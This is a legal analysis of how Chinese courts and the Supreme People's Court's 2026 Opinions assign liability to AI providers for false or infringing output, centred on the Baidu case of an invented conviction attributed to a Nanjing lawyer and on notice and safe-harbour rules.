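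### The invented conviction

Li Xiaoliang, a Nanjing lawyer, brought the case that went against a provider. When he searched for his own name on Baidu in September 2024, its "AI smart answer" panel stated that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for an explosives offence, beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. He sued for deletion, a public apology and more than 450,000 yuan for lost work, lost business and distress. The Jiangbei New Area court in Nanjing found that Baidu had infringed his reputation, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment. By September 2026, *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), published in the court newspaper People's Court Daily, had cited both this ruling and the campus case to show that hallucination claims could succeed or fail.

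Baidu argued technical neutrality and the limits of the technology in its defense. According to a Red Star News report carried in 网易's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026), Baidu said on appeal that the model had matched the lawyer's photograph to a source about someone with the same name. It argued that it could not have foreseen this and that the question had influenced the answer. The lawyer replied that he had not thought of searching for his own prison sentence and had clicked on a phrase that Baidu recommended.

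Accounts differ on the origin of the conviction. A People's Court Daily article reposted as 清河门宣传's *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026) says that the AI invented the sentence and that no such judgment existed. But Red Star News described the screenshot as including a link titled as a criminal judgment in an explosives case against a Li Xiaoliang. If that judgment was real, the system had attributed another man's conviction to the lawyer. The answer was false about him either way, but in the second case, checking that the cited source existed would not have caught the error.

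The courts' reasoning covers both possibilities because it rests on what Baidu's system did with the material. The system had combined text and a photograph into one answer that clearly identified the lawyer, and had displayed it publicly. The courts considered this "content output", which went beyond the "information integration" of ordinary search. A provider that actively processes and publishes information has a higher duty to review it and control the risks. The courts found that the suggested search phrases did not amount to infringement, although some of them also linked the lawyer to prison.

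The lawyer had notified Baidu by sending a letter to its legal department and complaining through its hotline, its email address and a Beijing government hotline. Reports differ on when he sent the letter. People's Court Daily says he wrote it after finding the false answer on 30 September 2024, whereas Red Star News, drawing on the judgment, dates it to 27 September. If the earlier date is right, the letter cannot have identified that answer, though it could have warned Baidu that its search pages were linking him to crime. Baidu replied to his complaints, but he maintained that the material was never properly blocked or kept returning.

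Liability does not appear to have depended on any of this. The reported reasoning bases fault on how Baidu generated and published the answer, and does not address whether it acted in time after a valid notice. If the courts had applied Article 1195, they would have had to decide whether the letter described the content precisely enough. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University quoted in Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), says the safe harbour could not apply because the system had created new false content. The published accounts do not report that either court expressly ruled on the safe harbour.

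Baidu had deleted the answer by the time of the hearing, so the court saw no need to order deletion. It ordered a written apology but no compensation, because the lawyer had not proved his losses. Baidu apologised only after he applied for enforcement. Its request for a retrial was still pending in September 2026. That month, its chatbot returned no relevant results when a reporter asked who the lawyer was, although it answered questions about other lawyers. Blocking a name is an effective way to stop a false accusation, but it also removes accurate answers. The lawyer complained that the missing results also affected people who share his name.

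### Why the results differ

How much control a provider had explains part of the pattern. A *Workers' Daily* commentary republished in 中财网's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) argues that liability depends on whether a provider's care matched its control. Baidu chose to combine a photograph with generated text and publish the result, whereas the LoRA platforms let users choose the character. Control explains the Guangzhou ruling less well, because the court held the site directly liable even though it had not helped build the model. The site did control access to the model, including which prompts to block.

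The user's part in the infringement matters at least as much. In the LoRA cases, users collected the pictures, trained the models and published them, so the platform rules could apply to the users' infringement. By contrast, the claimant in Guangzhou supplied little more than the character's name, and the lawyer in Nanjing asked a question about himself. When someone publishes AI output as their own, a court may hold that person responsible instead. The same *Workers' Daily* report describes a blogger whose AI-written article falsely presented an unrelated company as a subsidiary of a well-known one. The Binjiang District court in Hangzhou ordered the blogger to publish a statement and pay 30,000 yuan for failing to check the article or label it clearly.

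The type of right affects what a claimant has to show. A picture can infringe copyright by being too similar to a protected work, whereas a false answer has to harm a protected interest such as reputation. The Interim Measures expressly forbid AI services from infringing reputation, but only require them to take effective measures to improve ordinary accuracy. Providers therefore had to take more care to avoid falsely saying that a lawyer had been convicted than to avoid giving false information about a college campus. The man who asked about the college had also not shown that the error injured any of his rights, while the lawyer's reputation had been harmed even without provable financial loss.

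Complaint handling seems to protect providers mainly when the infringing material comes from someone else. It helped the Medusa platform. The OECD's automated summary *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) describes another case, in which a court cleared an AI search service that displayed links to pirated television programmes. The court found that the service had acted promptly and lacked intent. Baidu's deletion after the lawsuit reduced what it had to do but did not remove its liability. The Hangzhou LoRA platform was liable for infringement it should have noticed without a complaint.

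Ma and colleagues see a consensus among the three copyright courts that AI platforms do not infringe directly when users supply the data and prompts and publish the results. This fits the Hangzhou and Shanghai decisions, but the Guangzhou court held the platform directly liable when the user had supplied only a prompt. The outcomes may differ because the Guangzhou site offered finished pictures while the other two offered training tools, or the courts may disagree about the law.

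In these cases, no higher court has settled whether a short prompt counts as the user's act or the provider's. All five began in district-level or internet courts, and the Hangzhou and Nanjing appeals went no further than intermediate courts. Ran and colleagues point out that earlier judgments in China inform later ones but do not bind them, so another court could decide the question either way.

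## The draft AI laws and the Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions

The courts decided these cases under general rules that mostly predate generative AI, while legal scholars were drafting AI statutes that would expressly cover providers. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, led a Model AI Law that has gone through several versions. A separate group of seven experts published a draft known as the Scholars' Draft in March 2024.

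Members of the two projects also worked together. Six of the seven scholars who wrote the Scholars' Draft joined Zhou Hui of CASS in Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024), a published discussion of why China needed an AI law. The journal's editors listed the Scholars' Draft and version 2.0 of the Model Law as separate proposals, and noted that the aims, structure and specific rules of an AI statute were still in dispute. Drafters have kept revising the safe harbour, among other rules. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* describes an updated academic proposal that would strengthen the safe harbour for generative AI providers, though MLex's summary does not identify the drafting group.

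### The Scholars' Draft

Article 87 of the Scholars' Draft, "Safe Harbor Rules for Service Providers" (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2024), closely follows Articles 1195 and 1197 of the Civil Code. Like them, it applies only when a user commits a tort. It adapts the Code's "necessary measures" to AI, listing blocking prompts and closing the user's account as examples.

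The drafting group included Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Cheng Ying is a different person from Cheng Xiao, the Tsinghua professor who treats AI output as the provider's own act. The draft does not attribute articles to individual members, so Article 87 is the group's proposal and does not reveal Cheng Ying's own reasons for extending the safe harbour.

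Article 87 would not help the provider whose chatbot falsely accused a schoolteacher of bribery, because the person who asked the question committed no tort. The teacher would have to rely on Article 85, which makes a provider liable for damage if it failed to fulfil its legal obligations. Those obligations include taking measures against generating false and harmful information, under Article 47. The teacher could therefore have a claim as soon as the chatbot first made the accusation, before sending any notice.

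A provider whose service counted as "critical AI" would be liable unless it proved that it was not at fault. The category covers AI that significantly affects a person's life, freedom or dignity, as well as foundation models (large general models on which other services are built) above "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and use. The draft does not set that level, but a leading chatbot could plausibly qualify.

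The draft by Zhang and colleagues includes one notice duty that does not depend on a user's wrongdoing. Under Article 74, if AI-generated biometric information is used maliciously or could identify a specific person, the provider must block, disconnect or delete it at the rights holder's request. The duty would cover a cloned face but not a written statement about a bribery conviction.

Article 88 would let a person injured by a defective AI product claim compensation from its producer or seller, but the draft refers to "AI products and services" throughout without defining either. Article 89 would allow punitive damages against anyone who knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing, if the circumstances were serious. Unlike Article 1207 of the Civil Code, it does not require death or serious physical harm. Under Article 90, the supplier of a foundation model would share liability if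 it knew or should have known that others were using the model illegally and took no measures, but suppliers of open-source models would be exempt.

### Fault and notice in the 2026 Opinions

The Supreme People's Court began drafting its own document in 2025. Its 24-article Opinions on AI disputes (2026) were released on 7 September 2026 and took effect that day. Article 3 makes fault liability the default. Courts may apply no-fault liability or presumed fault only where a statute expressly provides for it, so they cannot adopt the Scholars' Draft's presumption for critical AI on their own.

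Article 3 leaves existing statutory presumptions in place. The Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault when a processor's handling of personal information causes damage, so Zhu's argument for applying that presumption to some false AI answers remains available.

Under Article 3, courts assessing fault must consider the setting in which people use the AI, its autonomy and transparency, and the risks it poses. They must also consider what developers and providers did to prevent infringement, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

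The notice rule for AI providers, in Article 7, applies to output that infringes reputation, privacy or other personality rights. It treats separately any output that a user maliciously induced.

| | Content the AI generated automatically | Content a user maliciously induced |
|---|---|---|
| User's liability | Not mentioned | Liable in tort |
| When the provider is liable | It did not take timely measures after notice | It did not take timely measures after notice |
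| Measures named as examples | Stopping generation | Stopping generation and blocking the relevant prompts |
| Extent of the provider's liability | "The harm caused" | As provided in Article 1195 |

The change in the left-hand column is more important. For automatically generated content, Article 7 drops Article 1195's requirement that a user committed the infringement, which the teacher's case could not meet. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), an article in the court's newspaper, describes this as applying the notice rule "by reference", meaning that courts borrow the rule for a situation its own terms don't cover.

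Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, gave the practical reasons in a CCTV News report, *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026). A model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt. Providers cannot know what every user will type, and they generate too much content to predict, review and intercept each infringement beforehand. But they can and should act once the victim has notified them.

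This is a good argument against a duty to check every answer, but a weaker one against having any duty at all before notice. A provider can build precautions into its service without reading individual answers. Baidu, for example, could have designed its system not to place a lawyer's photograph beside a generated criminal record unless it had reliably established that both belonged to the same person.

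The drafters also gave a legal reason for applying the safe harbour by analogy. According to People's Court Daily, they considered infringement by generative AI highly similar to ordinary online infringement in its parties, the values at stake and its context. In the commentary *规则转译*, Sun Haoliang (2026), a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, puts more weight on the differences, chiefly that an AI provider has no stored copy to delete. Sun therefore sees Article 7 as extending the safe harbour from the distribution of content to its generation.

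The similarity is strongest when a user deliberately requests defamatory material. The teacher's case differs because there is no infringing user, and Cheng Xiao's question of whose statement the answer is remains open. Article 7 sets out when a provider must pay, but it does not classify the provider as an intermediary or as the author.

### How far Article 7 reaches

Article 1195 limits the provider's liability to the enlarged part of the damage, but the first half of Article 7 refers to "the harm caused". Suppose a chatbot had made the false accusation against the accountant in the earlier example, who lost 30,000 yuan before the notice and 70,000 after it. The provider would owe 70,000 yuan if "the harm caused" means harm caused by the failure to act, or 100,000 if it means all the harm caused by the output.

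The accountant can argue for the larger sum based on the difference in wording, since the second half of the same article refers expressly to Article 1195. There is also no infringing user to pay the first 30,000. But the narrower reading is more convincing, because the provider's failure to act after the notice did not cause the earlier loss, and the drafters presented the rule as an analogy to the safe harbour. To recover the first 30,000, a claimant would need to show that the provider was already at fault when the chatbot made the accusation.

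Article 7 does not exclude such a claim. It makes a provider liable for ignoring a notice but does not require a notice for every claim. Article 3 still applies, and several of its factors concern precautions that a provider takes before anyone complains. On this reading, the Nanjing courts could still have held Baidu liable for how it generated and displayed the lawyer's supposed conviction. A provider would reply that the heading of Article 7 directs courts to determine a provider's liability "prudently", and that Zhou's explanation rejects advance review. This argument would help a provider with reasonable safeguards more than one with none.

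The Opinions have no separate article on knowledge without notice. People's Court Daily reports that the court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, nevertheless did not rule out applying Article 1197 to providers that ignore obvious infringement. In the committee's view, companies cannot take the profits without the liability. Article 1197 fits well where an image service sees a user repeatedly request sexual pictures of the same classmate. It fits the teacher's case less well, because it also presupposes a user who infringes.

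The word "maliciously" makes it unclear which half of Article 7 applies to some users. For example, a person might ask a leading question about "the scandals" of a named official without knowing whether there were any and without intending to obtain a falsehood. A court would probably apply the first half of the article to the provider and judge the user's own liability by ordinary fault, especially if the user published the answer.

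Article 7 favours the victim if the accusation returns in different words, because the provider must stop generating "infringing content", which includes a paraphrase of the same false accusation. But Article 3 makes technical possibility relevant to fault, so a court could excuse a recurrence on much the same grounds as Xu and Cheng Xiao would. Article 7 sets no deadline and does not specify whether the victim must send a new notice when the accusation returns. Requiring a notice for every paraphrase would defeat the purpose of the rule, since the provider already knows of the falsehood.

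The right measures also depend on who controls the model. Under Article 2, courts are to distinguish general from specialised models and open-source from closed ones, and to divide responsibility among developers, providers and users according to the control each has. A company that rents access to another firm's model usually cannot retrain it, but it can filter the answers its own customers see. If a notice is sent only to that company, the same accusation may remain available through every other service built on the model.

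Article 7 requires the notice to contain preliminary evidence and the rights holder's real identity. Sun reads this as removing the need for a web address, which people harmed by a chatbot's answer usually cannot supply. The article provides for notice from the rights holder, whereas Xu would also have accepted notice from a stranger who saw the answer. For automatically generated content, the article does not mention a counter-declaration or liability for a mistaken notice. A court could borrow these rules from Articles 1195 and 1196 of the Civil Code, but until one does, a provider that receives a doubtful complaint has more reason to suppress the answer than to defend it.

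### Deepfakes and injunctions

Victims of deepfakes may not need the notice rule. Under Article 4, anyone who uses AI to create an identifiable digital likeness of a person without consent, and then uses or publishes it, infringes that person's rights unless a statute provides otherwise. The same applies to training a system on someone's voice to produce a recognisable imitation. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) notes that the Beijing Internet Court recognised such a claim in April 2024, in China's first case on an AI-generated voice. Article 4 refers to the "actor", not the user, so a company that itself builds a clone of a named person's voice could be liable without receiving a notice.

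Article 8 applies the Civil Code's injunction for personality rights to AI. Si Yanli, deputy head of the court's research office, gave the example of a person whose face appears in a fabricated sexual video. In China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), Si explains that the victim can apply for an order before the main dispute is over if they can show that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. The court can order the user to stop, and the platform and the AI provider to take measures that prevent further harm.

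This gives a victim another option if a provider disputes or ignores a notice. Shen Weixing, head of an AI law institute at Tsinghua University, cautions in the CCTV interview *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that such orders must not exceed what is necessary. For example, blocking every answer about a person could go too far if only one statement is false.

### AI products

The Opinions also address product liability. Sun explains that this liability covers AI in physical form, such as self-driving cars, because these products act directly on people and property. To decide whether a product is defective, courts consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn on its own and how much the user controls it.

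Sun places generative AI under fault liability because it mainly outputs information and does not directly cause physical harm. This supports the Hangzhou Internet Court's decision to treat a chatbot as a service. Medical and financial uses call for greater care from the provider but do not change the basis of liability. The distinction is less convincing when information leads to injury. On Sun's account, a patient injured by taking a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice would have to prove fault, while a person injured by a defective medical robot would not.

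The Opinions' procedural rules make fault easier to prove, but they do not presume it. According to Sun, courts can collect evidence that a party cannot obtain. If the party controlling electronic data refuses without good reason to produce it, the court can presume that the other side's claim is true. These rules could give the teacher access to the provider's test results and complaint logs, but the teacher would first have to know what to ask for.

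### Copyright

Article 7 covers only personality rights, so the Ultraman cases would fall under Article 12. Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, explained the court's approach in Beijing Youth Daily's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026). No one escapes liability merely because an AI generated the content, and each party's responsibility should match its control and duty of care. Courts consider the technology and business model, each party's part in generating the content, who supplied the training data, the measures taken and the profits made.

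These factors resemble those the Hangzhou courts used in the second Ultraman case. They are also consistent with the different result in Guangzhou, because they include each party's role in generating the content. Responding promptly to a complaint counts as one of the measures taken, but Article 12 does not make notice a condition of liability. If a user has infringed copyright, Article 1195 still applies separately.

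The rights holder must first show that the AI generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, training process and the model's operation, with scientific support if necessary. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences quoted in Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026), considers this the most significant advance in the copyright rules because it opens the "black box" to the courts. Li describes the burden as falling on the developer. A provider that rents a model may not have the training records, as in the Guangzhou case, so a rights holder may need to sue the developer as well.

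People who release free open-source code receive more protection. If they publicly explain a component's function and security risks, a court may find them not liable for infringement by others who use it. In commentary cited by Yicai, the drafters justify this by saying that such developers earn nothing from the licence and generally cannot control later uses.

The court left open whether AI output can itself be a copyrighted work and whether training on works without permission infringes copyright. According to the commentary, some compared training to human learning and considered individual licences too expensive. Opponents answered that models can reproduce works or compete with them, and that the existing fair-use provisions leave no room for training. The answer on training would affect AI companies' costs far more than the notice rule does, because it concerns every work in the training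 data, not only the outputs that someone complains about.

### Legal force and the missing statute

The Opinions guide courts in applying existing law. The Supreme People's Court Monitor (2025), a blog that follows the court's work, distinguishes judicial interpretations from policy documents, and the Opinions appear to be policy documents. A member of the adjudication committee quoted in People's Court Daily called them a "normative document", and their preamble describes them as guidance based on the Civil Code and other statutes. Lower courts have strong reasons to follow guidance from the court that can overturn their decisions. But a judgment against an AI provider still needs a basis in the Code, which is another reason to read "the harm caused" narrowly.

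Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, observes that Chinese courts sometimes reached different results before September 2026. Under the Opinions, higher courts can reduce those differences by taking over cases that would establish a rule or unify the law. The drafters also plan to publish reference cases and answers to judges' questions on matters the Opinions left open. A higher court's ruling on a criminal conviction invented by an AI would be especially useful, since it could decide whether a provider can be at fault before receiving notice.

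China still had no dedicated AI law when the court issued the Opinions. In June 2026, the Hong Kong journal essay *中國人工智能立法* (2026) reported that the government had committed to more research on AI legislation and would then draft a law. The essay warned against building the law around a list of risks, because AI systems differ in their abilities and uses. In July, Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm newsletter, reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, intended to speed up the legislation. China's current five-year plan also calls for rules on the responsibilities of AI developers, operators and users, but does not specify whether providers should have a safe harbour.
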